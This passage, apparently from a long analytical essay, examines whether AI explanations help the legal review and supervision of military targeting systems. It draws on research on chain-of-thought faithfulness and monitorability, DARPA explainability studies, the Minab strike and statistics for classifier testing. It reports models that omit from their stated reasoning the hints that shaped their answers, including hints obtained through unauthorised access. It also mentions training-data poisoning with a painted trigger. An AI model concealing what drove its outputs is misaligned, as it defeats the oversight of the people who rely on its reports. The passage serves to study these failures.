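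Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering, as later models are. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models with this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude's chains mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. The rates were 20% and 29% for hints that a model ought to have reported, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Claude's chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are not evidence that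 a chain discloses what influenced the answer. Both models also mentioned hints less often on the harder of the two question sets.

A targeting file may contain hints of this kind. One report on the warehouse might include a remark that a colonel is already sure it holds shells. If that remark changes the model's recommendation, but the model gives only lorries and guards as its reasons, the commander may take the recommendation as independent support for the colonel's view.

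A chain of thought that doesn't mention the remark is only weak evidence that the remark didn't tip the recommendation. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. Suppose also that the model mentions such a remark in 25% of the cases where it mattered and never otherwise. If the chain doesn't mention it, the probability that it mattered falls only to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%. The 25% figure comes from a model released in early 2025, and a buyer would have to measure the rate for the system on offer.

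In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. This happened for 13% of the question pairs with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had usually failed to mention Chen's hints, so a supplier could truthfully quote either a poor result or an almost perfect one for the same model. The buyer's advisers can run both tests without the model's weights. For instance, they could add and remove the colonel's remark, or ask whether the warehouse is a likelier ammunition store than the barn next to it and then swap the two.

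### What a chain of thought can still reveal

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains of thought are worth reading even though they are incomplete. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the chain can detect the behaviour they are looking for. One reason for their view is that a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard problems, then, the chain is part of the calculation. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to.

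This helps to explain Chen's results, because a model can adopt a hinted answer without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when hints took real work to exploit, the chains nearly always revealed their use. If the system identified the warehouse by matching lorry movements across forty reports, the chain would probably show the matching, and an officer could find a mistake in it. If the system simply deferred to a colonel, the chain might not show it, because deferring requires no working. Chains of thought are therefore least reliable about crude influences, which are among those a reviewer would most want to exclude.

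Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call the opportunity to monitor models' chains of thought fragile. Further training could make the chains less informative, and future models might reason without words. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI still found most leading models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

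A reviewer who accepts chains of thought as evidence would therefore have to retest them whenever the supplier changes the model. Maven may soon need a different model. Shortly before the war, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though it was unclear which of them Maven would use.

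### Citations and the school in Minab

A language model's citations can also be wrong. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four search engines that used language models. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Newer systems may do better. An officer can find such errors before a strike by opening the sources, but there is no comparable record for checking a model's claim that the lorries led to its conclusion.

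But a citation can match the record when the record is wrong. On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian officials give higher figures. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door and was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's record still labelled the building a military target when the record reached Central Command. If a system had recommended the building as a target and cited that record, an officer checking the citation would have found that it matched the record.

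The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. An officer therefore has to check how old the cited item is and whether anything elsewhere contradicts it. Even a warning that intelligence is old may not stop a strike. Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

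How much AI contributed is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target lists. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since officers may have trusted Maven to catch old data even if no model had proposed the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. As of late November,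 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

In such an inquiry, a log of citations would show which records the system had put in front of officers, and when. The model's rationales are also worth saving, even if they are unfaithful, because investigators need to know what the officers read. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Neither the log nor the rationales would establish why the model made its recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that this can be hard to reconstruct for complex systems, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

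Source citations are therefore better evidence about the target than the model's stated reasons, provided someone opens the source and checks its date. They are no better as evidence about the model. To test whether the drone image influenced the warehouse recommendation, the adviser can remove the image from the file and run the system again. As with occlusion, the recommendation may stay the same if another report contains the same information.

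Citations and stated reasons do not show how the system will handle the next target. An adviser could check hundreds of randomly chosen citations from the trial and find no errors, but the next file may concern a different country, with older imagery and fewer reports, and the decisive note may again be in a tool the system cannot search.

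## Do explanations help users and commanders, especially when time is short?

A reviewer can spend weeks on a file, but an officer supervising a targeting system in combat may have only seconds for each recommendation. An explanation would help that officer if it made wrong recommendations easier to spot. Researchers must test people to find out whether it does, because users can misunderstand a faithful explanation or trust an unfaithful one.

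### DARPA's explainable AI program

Much of the early evidence comes from the explainable AI program that DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. Clancey recalls in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that its goal was to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. David Gunning, who managed the program, wrote in his 2016 slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that a user might want to know why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it fails and how to correct it.

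DARPA set two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a system searches masses of images, video and text, flags an event such as two lorries loading, and explains why. An intelligence analyst then decides whether to pursue the event or dismiss it as a false alarm. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone on several missions. The system explains the drone's behaviour in a review after each mission, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next. Nobody would read explanations of the drone's actions during flight, even in DARPA's original plan.

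*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The twelfth team first reviewed earlier research, in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). In their model, an explanation changes the user's *mental model*, or idea of how the system works. A better mental model should improve the user's performance and lead to appropriate trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

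Researchers can measure each of these steps separately by asking users whether an explanation satisfied them, having them predict what the system will do next, scoring their work and recording when they follow the system's advice. A user may do well on one measure and badly on another. The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the program, had the teams compare the same system with full explanations, partial explanations and none. It also had them test an ordinary system that could not produce explanations, to check whether making a system explainable had reduced its accuracy.

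Gunning and Aha don't mention legal review. In the closest work they describe, a team at Oregon State University designed tools for acceptance testing, the trials a buyer runs before taking delivery. The tools would let test pilots search thousands of a system's decisions for flaws. A legal reviewer could use what the pilots found, but the program had no plan to test whether explanations helped anyone reach a legal finding. Salmanowitz's legal case for explanations depended on the program's success, so it relied on research with a different purpose.

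### What the program found about users

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), by Gunning and three colleagues, reviews a program whose teams tested about 12,700 people, most of them online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that is weak evidence that the explanations were good. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The paper concludes that no single kind of explanation suited every user and task.

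One study behind these conclusions, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), used a system that answered questions about photographs, such as what a man in the picture was doing. Ninety participants saw photographs with questions and predicted whether the system would answer each one correctly. A control group of 15 saw no explanations. The other five groups of 15 saw explanations, including heatmaps, labels on objects and written descriptions, in alternate blocks of trials.

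All five groups predicted better than the control group, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. That is encouraging, since a supervising officer most needs help then. But the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 10,513 trials, because they came from only 90 people and the statistical test appears to have treated every trial as independent.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. When the system was wrong, they predicted worse with explanations they had rated as more helpful. The group that could redraw the heatmap and watch the answer change was more confident than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. People who received every kind of explanation did no better than the rest, and interviews suggested that they had too much to read and that some explanations contradicted others. An operator's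 statement that a munition's explanations are helpful is therefore very weak evidence that the operator can catch its errors.

The accuracy of explanations also matters. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), Nourani, Roy and colleagues, including Vibhav Gogate, who led a DARPA team, recruited 160 people online to answer questions about videos, in a task presented as judging a cooking contest. A quarter of the participants had no AI. The rest saw answers from an AI that was right on 16 of the 20 questions. One group saw only these answers, another also saw the system's own explanations, and a third saw the answers with explanations that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate.

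Participants who saw accurate explanations made significantly fewer errors than any other group. Seeing only the AI's answers gave no significant benefit. Participants who saw inaccurate explanations made more errors than those who saw only the answers or had no AI at all. They lost faith in the system and often rejected correct answers. Participants could take as long as they liked, so time pressure can't explain this.

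People rated the inaccurate explanations as less useful, probably because they looked wrong. The heatmaps that failed the faithfulness tests pose a different danger because they look right. A heatmap that falsely highlights a tank's turret would be more likely to make an officer trust the classifier too much than too little.

Nourani and colleagues also asked participants to predict the AI's answers to new questions. Those who had seen explanations did about as well as those who had not. With about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. But people who used explanations to judge particular answers apparently learned little about how the system would behave next, which a commander needs to know to anticipate a weapon's effects.

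### Learning when a partner will fail

Players in another DARPA study did learn to anticipate failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three attackers. The player could command both groups or hand one to an AI. The researchers had planted faults that made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. One fault made it stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd.

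Players then studied replays with explanations of the factors behind each of the AI's actions. Afterwards they understood better when the AI would fail, chose better moments to use it and scored higher. Many moved their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter. Players did not improve significantly when they played with the AI before seeing any explanations. But the explanations seem to have come last for everyone, so practice may account for some of the gain.

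The problem was easier than the munition's classifier would be, because the faults followed short rules that the researchers had written, whereas nobody wrote the rule that makes the classifier respond to sand. The players also had a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud. They did all this after the battle, because the team had decided the AI was too complex to explain in real time.

Some players resisted even correct explanations. A few saw the AI fail, declared it terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, saying, for example, that big enemies scared it. Another of DARPA's teams, at Rutgers University, studied the same habit in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Without help, people expected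 an image classifier to label pictures as they would. They predicted its labels better after seeing examples chosen to correct this belief. A soldier who recognises a tank by its turret will probably assume the munition does the same.

Druce and colleagues had first tried to explain an AI that played the arcade game Amidar and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. To explain a move, they altered the situation and checked whether the AI would have moved differently, but they found no consistent pattern. They suspected their explanation software until they ran the game with fewer enemies or with part of the board already completed, and the AI's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, and the researchers concluded that its actions were fundamentally unexplainable. If a supplier can't produce a sensible explanation for a targeting model, then, the fault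 may lie in the model, and the buyer can check by changing the scenes as this team did.

### When the advice is wrong

The most cited later experiment is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). People judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answered questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as people are. In many earlier studies, the AI had been much better than its users, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. In this experiment, the AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

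Explanations can improve officers' overall accuracy while also leading them to approve more unlawful targets. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, of which 90 are lawful and 10 are not. Without explanations, officers approve 90% of the lawful targets and 50% of the unlawful ones, so they decide correctly in 81 + 5 = 86 cases. With explanations, they approve 95% and 70%, and decide correctly in 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 cases, but the number of unlawful targets they approve rises from five to seven. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate figures on how often officers approve unlawful targets and how often they reject lawful ones.

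Other studies have also found that explanations add little to the AI's answer. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified biological species in pictures, a hard visual task rather like telling similar vehicles apart. They were more accurate and less uncertain with AI help. But they did not do significantly better when the AI also explained its answer, and they were no better at the task afterwards without the AI.

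*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something, and in cases where the AI alone was better than the person. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. An army may have good reasons to keep an officer in charge of a strike, including accountability, but it can't assume that the officer will correct the system's mistakes or that an explanation will help much.

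An average over so many experiments can hide cases where explanations help. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found conflicting results on whether interactive explanations increase trust. It attributes the conflict to differences in users, tasks, explanations and measures, which make it hard to generalise from any one study.

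*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People decided whether to read an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Explanations helped little when the maze was easy or when using the explanation took as much work as solving the maze.

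A path drawn through a maze is unusually good evidence, because anyone who follows it can see whether it runs into a wall. Highlighting a vehicle's turret in colour doesn't let an officer check the classifier's answer in this way. He can look at the vehicle himself, but he could have done that without the highlighting. A decision-support system's citation of a drone image is more like the maze path, because the officer can check the image.

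Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people with designs that, for instance, made them decide for themselves first or wait for the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but they take time, and people liked the most effective ones least.

### Seconds for each target

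Alipour and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how long explanations take, though they did not set out to measure this. Participants completed as many trials as they could in sessions of at most an hour.

| Group | Trials per person | Longest possible average per trial |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 275 | 13 seconds |
| Heatmap | 122 | 30 seconds |
| Object labels, relations and text | 84 | 43 seconds |
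| Every kind of explanation | 56 | 64 seconds |

About half the trials in the last three groups had no explanation. If those took 13 seconds each, a trial with a heatmap took about 46 seconds. Participants spent part of that time rating the explanation, which an officer would not have to do, but even a simple overlay probably slowed the participants down considerably.

Explanations can also save time. In the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people with explanations finished faster than people who saw only the AI's answers, perhaps because they had less video to search. The group with inaccurate explanations also finished faster but made more errors. A commander who judged an explanation tool by how quickly officers worked through recommendations might choose one that led them to make more mistakes.

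Few experiments vary how much time people have to decide. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) did so in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to aliens. Time pressure changed how people used different kinds of AI help and made some kinds more useful. People who tended to rely too much on the AI also used the help differently from those who didn't. A supplier therefore can't assume that an interface that worked in an unhurried trial will work in combat, or work equally well for every officer.

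People in a hurry may follow an AI's advice even when it is random. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in about two thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers, and the experiment did not compare different explanations. It does show that a hurried person can be a weak check on an AI when nothing on the screen lets them test its advice.

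Research with drone operators has mostly been about screen design. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) recommends icons and animations instead of text, an adaptive level of detail, and a way for operators to check explanations. It also recommends prioritising behaviour that could endanger the mission. A designer of a targeting system who followed this advice too literally might leave out dangers to civilians that did not threaten the mission. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a chat interface with a dashboard for operators who must monitor both the drone's flight and attacks on its network. It argues that these operators' needs are too varied for one kind of explanation.

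None of these experiments had serving officers choose real targets. The best-known account of officers doing so concerns Lavender, the Israeli system for marking suspected fighters. *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. One said that early in the war he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the article, officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, but the army did not require them to find out why it had marked someone or to examine the underlying intelligence.

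The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives. The two accounts conflict on what officers did, and no published record of the approvals resolves the disagreement.

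If the officer's account is right, an explanation on the screen would probably have changed little. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrong at the reported error rate. Checking that the target is male would catch few of these errors, because a man wrongly marked as a fighter passes the check. At the 46 seconds estimated for a heatmap, the officer could review only 78 targets an hour. Commanders who wanted 180 would have to assign more than twice as many officers or tell officers to skip the explanations.

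Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, a headquarters working through a list of suspects can usually choose how long to think, so a 20-second review there is largely a decision about staffing and priorities.

### Wood's argument

Wood makes the most developed argument that explanations are overrated in war. He notes that many autonomous weapons use no AI or only simple AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, needs no explanation, and its user only has to predict when it will work. For opaque systems, he thinks the value of an explanation depends on how closely people supervise the weapon.

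Explanations have "zero value" during a mission that nobody supervises, he writes, because nobody is there to read them. He also doubts that commanders could usefully read them beforehand, because they can't know which objects the weapon will encounter, from what angle or in what light. A list of every explanation the weapon might give would be too long to use, and a shorter list might leave out the case that matters.

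Wood accepts that explanations might help when a person can stop the weapon or must approve each attack, but sees several risks. An officer who has watched a system perform well may come to treat its explanations as justifications and miss a flawed one. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, while a full one may take too long to read in combat or require a computer scientist to interpret. Explanations may also lead commanders to assume that anyone trained on one system can operate another, or that an explainable system is automatically acceptable to use.

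He thinks explanations are clearly valuable for engineers, but for soldiers he puts more weight on long experience with one system. He compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind, but after long training with it can tell when it is likely to misbehave. A stranger with a written guide to the dog's behaviour would do worse.

Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, and argues that a more explainable system would not have addressed those causes.

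The experiments support his warnings about supervised weapons better than they support a general rule against explanations, because users in DARPA's studies sometimes caught errors with the help of explanations. His comparison with a dog also assumes that the handler finds out what the dog did. After a loitering munition strikes, its operator may never learn whether it hit a tank or a tractor. When the supplier retrains the classifier, some of the operator's experience will be with the old model. Operators could gain experience in simulation instead, if the simulated scenes resemble the real ones.

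### When a commander has hours

Wood's claim about reading explanations beforehand is the easiest to challenge. In the StarCraft study, players learned from old replays that the AI failed under certain conditions, and they used this in new battles without reading anything more. They didn't need an explanation of every situation, because one general rule covered many. Wood concedes that knowing why a weapon selects certain targets might help soldiers learn its limits faster.

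Suppose a commander has an evening to decide whether to release the munition the next morning over farmland where enemy armour has been moving. If she knows that the classifier tends to mistake machines on pale ground for armour, she can keep the munition away from a gravel quarry where excavators work. The warning is short and she can apply it before launch, but it has to be true, and it won't help her avoid a harvester that drives into the area overnight.

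Users of decision-support systems also often have hours. Maven reportedly produced possible targets before the attack on Iran began, and an ammunition store in a warehouse will usually still be there hours later. An officer with that much time can open the cited drone image, look for newer ones and run the system again without the colonel's remark. She can also write down her own view of the warehouse before she sees the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that this would make her less likely to follow bad advice.

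Extra time won't help if she spends it only on reading the system's reasons. In the video experiment, inaccurate explanations misled people even though they had no time limit. She could spend an evening reading a language model's arguments for striking the warehouse, and she might end up more confident without learning anything new about the building.

Wood's division between engineers and users is also less clear at the planning stage. In DARPA's autonomy task, operators studied a drone's past behaviour to decide which missions to give it next. A commander's staff could do the same with recordings from the munition's earlier flights, if the unit had kept them and a technical specialist helped. The staff would look for faults, as an engineer would, but they would use what they found to decide where to send the weapon the next day.

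## Are tests enough, and what can explanations add to them?

If a munition's classifier confuses excavators with armoured vehicles, a commander needs to know this to keep the munition away from places like gravel quarries. Testers could discover the error by trying the classifier on a few excavators, without using an explanation method. This raises the question of whether a legal review needs anything more than good tests.

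The rules on distinction and indiscriminate weapons concern what a weapon strikes, regardless of why it strikes. Reviewers already rely heavily on measurements for other weapons. Buchan lists test results, computer modelling, laboratory studies and ballistics information among what a reviewer has to understand. Tests are also easier to check than explanations, because the buyer can choose the pictures, run them through the classifier and count the mistakes without interpreting a coloured overlay. The main doubt about tests is how far their results apply beyond the test conditions.

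### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers show the classifier 3,000 civilian vehicles and it labels none of them armoured. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate the munition would mislabel 100 civilian vehicles in 100,000 encounters, and the clean record can't rule this out. To bring the figure down to 10, the testers would need 30,000 trials without an error. A single error in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and three errors would raise it to about 0.26%.

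An error rate of 0.1% is more serious when armoured vehicles are rare. If 1,000 of every 100,000 vehicles the munition scans are armoured, and it recognises them all, it will also mislabel up to 99 civilian vehicles as armoured, so as many as one in eleven of the vehicles it selects could be civilian. If only 100 are armoured, about half of those it selects could be civilian. A test with equal numbers of tanks and lorries doesn't show this effect, so the reviewer also needs an estimate of the mix of vehicles that will be on the roads.

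The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A camera on a test flight may take 100 pictures of the same parked lorry in the same light. If 3,000 pictures came from 30 such flights, and the classifier treated all the pictures from a flight alike, the testers effectively ran 30 trials. The bound is then about 10%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

A bigger problem is that the bound holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Six kinds of ground, three kinds of weather and two times of day make 36 combinations. If the testers spread 3,000 clean trials evenly over them, each combination gets about 83, and the bound for any one of them is 3.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% in every combination would take 108,000 trials, which still wouldn't account for the season, the camera angle or how the enemy disguises its tanks. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*,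 Assaad and Dorsey (2025) consider it almost impossible to assemble a data set that captures every aspect of a military environment, and add that simulations can't fully reproduce battle either.

In practice, testers use a classifier's results under some combinations of conditions to predict how it will perform under others. They assume, for example, that a classifier that works at noon and at four o'clock will also work at two. These assumptions let them run far fewer trials, but each one is a guess about what the classifier responds to.

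### When knowing the reason changes the forecast

Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation, a good record may be "more luck than judgement". The 95% bound already allows for the fact that chance alone could produce a clean record, but not for the possibility that the test pictures differ from the battlefield in some way that affects the classifier.

A small calculation shows when a reason helps. The reviewer thinks it equally likely that the classifier relies on the vehicle or on the ground. She expects it to label 95% of forest pictures correctly if it relies on the vehicle, and 60% if it relies on the ground. It would pass the desert trials either way, so even a million of them would not change the odds. The table gives her forecast for the forest after different kinds of evidence. She assumes that an overlay colours the vehicle 80% of the time when the classifier relies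 on the vehicle and 40% when it doesn't, and that a trial with the ground swapped gives the right answer 95% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance that it relies on the vehicle | Expected accuracy in forest |
|---|---|---|
| Desert trials only | 50% | 78% |
| Desert trials and an overlay that colours the vehicle | 67% | 83% |
| Desert trials and a swap of the ground that leaves the labels unchanged | 95% | 93% |
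| Desert trials and twenty forest trials, all correct | over 99.9% | 95% |

The overlay barely changes the forecast because it often colours the vehicle anyway. Twenty forest trials change it more than either explanation does. On their own, twenty clean trials would show only that the error rate in forest is below about 14%. They are so informative here because the reviewer has already narrowed the possibilities to two with very different expected results. An explanation is useful when it gives the reviewer two such possibilities that a small trial can distinguish.

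Buchan's argument is therefore strongest for conditions that nobody can sample. It is weak when the conditions of use match those of the trials, such as the same desert, season and vehicles, because the trials already measure what the reviewer wants to know and an explanation would hardly change her forecast. Goussac and Liivoja go further in their Lieber Institute article, writing that a system's reliability can be difficult or even impossible to assess without an explanation of how it gets from input to output. "Impossible" seems too strong when testers can sample the conditions of use.

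A classifier may also rely on a relevant feature that is not enough to identify every target. One that relies on turrets will miss tanks whose turrets are hidden behind branches, so the reviewer needs to know about forests as well as the classifier. An enemy could also tamper with the training images so that a painted symbol changes the label, and ordinary trials would miss this fault however many were run.

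### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

A state may not be able to get both the best test results and the best explanations from a weapon. The usual reason, according to a summary by the Asser Institute (2024), a research institute for international law, is that more transparent algorithms are typically simpler so that people can follow them, which makes their predictions less accurate. A weapon that uses such an algorithm therefore makes more errors.

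In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), Kwik and van Engers argue that humanitarian law requires a minimum of both performance and explainability, and that once a weapon reaches both minimums, performance should come first. According to the Asser Institute, the principles from which they derive this include the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians.

Suppose a buyer has three vehicle classifiers to choose from. Classifier A mislabels 0.5% of civilian vehicles, and nobody can explain why. Classifier B mislabels 1%, and its supplier can show which parts of a vehicle affect the label. Classifier C mislabels 4%, but people can follow every step of how it assigns a label. If the legal limit were 2% and the law also required the kind of explanation B's supplier can give, A would fail for lack of an explanation and C for its error rate, so the buyer would choose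 B. But if a post-hoc method could produce a similar explanation of A, the buyer would have to choose A, because it makes fewer errors than B. The choice therefore depends on the minimum standards for accuracy and explanation, and on whether an explanation counts if it may not be faithful to the classifier.

Putting performance first is sensible, since a good explanation of a munition does not reduce the harm to the civilians it hits. But this is safe only if the buyer measures performance in the conditions where the weapon will be used. For example, Li and colleagues' radar networks did better on the ordinary test images before retraining, when they relied more on the grass in the images.

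In the 2019 version of her paper, Rudin, who criticised the husky heatmaps, calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record. She reports that a list of three short rules predicted new arrests about as well as the courts' COMPAS program. She also argues that a readable model lets engineers find and correct mistakes in their data, which may make the finished model more accurate. When many different models fit the same data about equally well, she expects at least one of them to be readable. A supplier therefore has a reason to look for a readable model, but may not find one.

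Pictures are harder because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's group built networks that compare patches of a new picture with patches of training pictures, called *prototypes*, and add up the weighted similarities. A vehicle classifier might give one patch a similarity of 0.8 to a known turret and another a similarity of 0.9 to known tracks. If the turret has a weight of 3 and the tracks a weight of 1, they add 2.4 and 0.9 to the total for "armoured military vehicle". An adviser can look at the patches and redo the sum. Rudin reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on photographs of birds. But the network learns how to score similarity in training, and that calculation remains opaque. A patch may match the known turret because both have sand behind them.

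Koh and colleagues' readable concept bottlenecks did worse than an ordinary network on the original bird photographs but better when the backgrounds were switched. The test with switched backgrounds is closer to the reviewer's problem. We can't infer much from either Koh's or Rudin's bird results about how readable networks would perform on small, blurred vehicles in radar or infrared images.

Rudin suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well, a rule that would fit well with the guideline on minimums. She also suggests a milder rule, that anyone who sells an opaque model must report how accurate a readable one would be. A defence ministry could put the milder rule in a tender. The supplier would have to train a second model on images it already has, and the buyer would learn how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing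 a readable model for this munition, instead of arguing about readability in general.

### One review of the vehicle classifier

The supplier of the loitering munition has offered only the ordinary network. Its clean record comes from 3,000 desert trials in which the civilian vehicles were cars and lorries. The buyer's adviser runs an attribution method on 300 randomly chosen pictures, and in most of them the method attributes much of the network's output to the ground. This is weak evidence that the network relies on the ground, since such methods also highlighted planted tags in networks that did not use them, but it suggests a trial that the buyer can afford.

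The testers collect 200 pictures of armoured vehicles on sand and 200 on grass, and the same numbers for excavators, bulldozers and other tracked civilian machines. They match the cameras, distances and angles, so that the ground is the main difference. The results might look like this:

| Labelled "armoured military vehicle" | On sand | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 196 of 200 (98%) | 122 of 200 (61%) |
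| Tracked civilian machines | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The attribution correctly showed that the ground affects the classifier, but it could not have predicted these numbers. The classifier is more likely to label any machine as armoured when it is on sand. It misses many tanks on grass, which is mainly a military problem, but it also selects almost one in six civilian machines on sand, which is a legal problem. Before the trial, a cautious reviewer would probably have restricted the munition to deserts because its record there was so good, which would have confined it to the ground where it makes its most dangerous mistakes.

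In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a set of slides for military lawyers, Kwik (2026) takes up the statement that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and asks what happens if an army uses the system in a desert. Kwik suggests that such a weapon may be acceptable where there are no civilians. This seems right, but only if the desert is empty, and a desert with a building site in it does not meet that condition.

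Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, see imposing such restrictions as one purpose of a review when a weapon can't comply with the law predictably and reliably. Here the reviewer could allow the munition only in areas where reconnaissance has found no civilian machinery that day. That condition follows from the second row of the table, and a commander can check it. The explanation would instead lead to a ban on use wherever the classifier may rely on the background, which no commander could apply.

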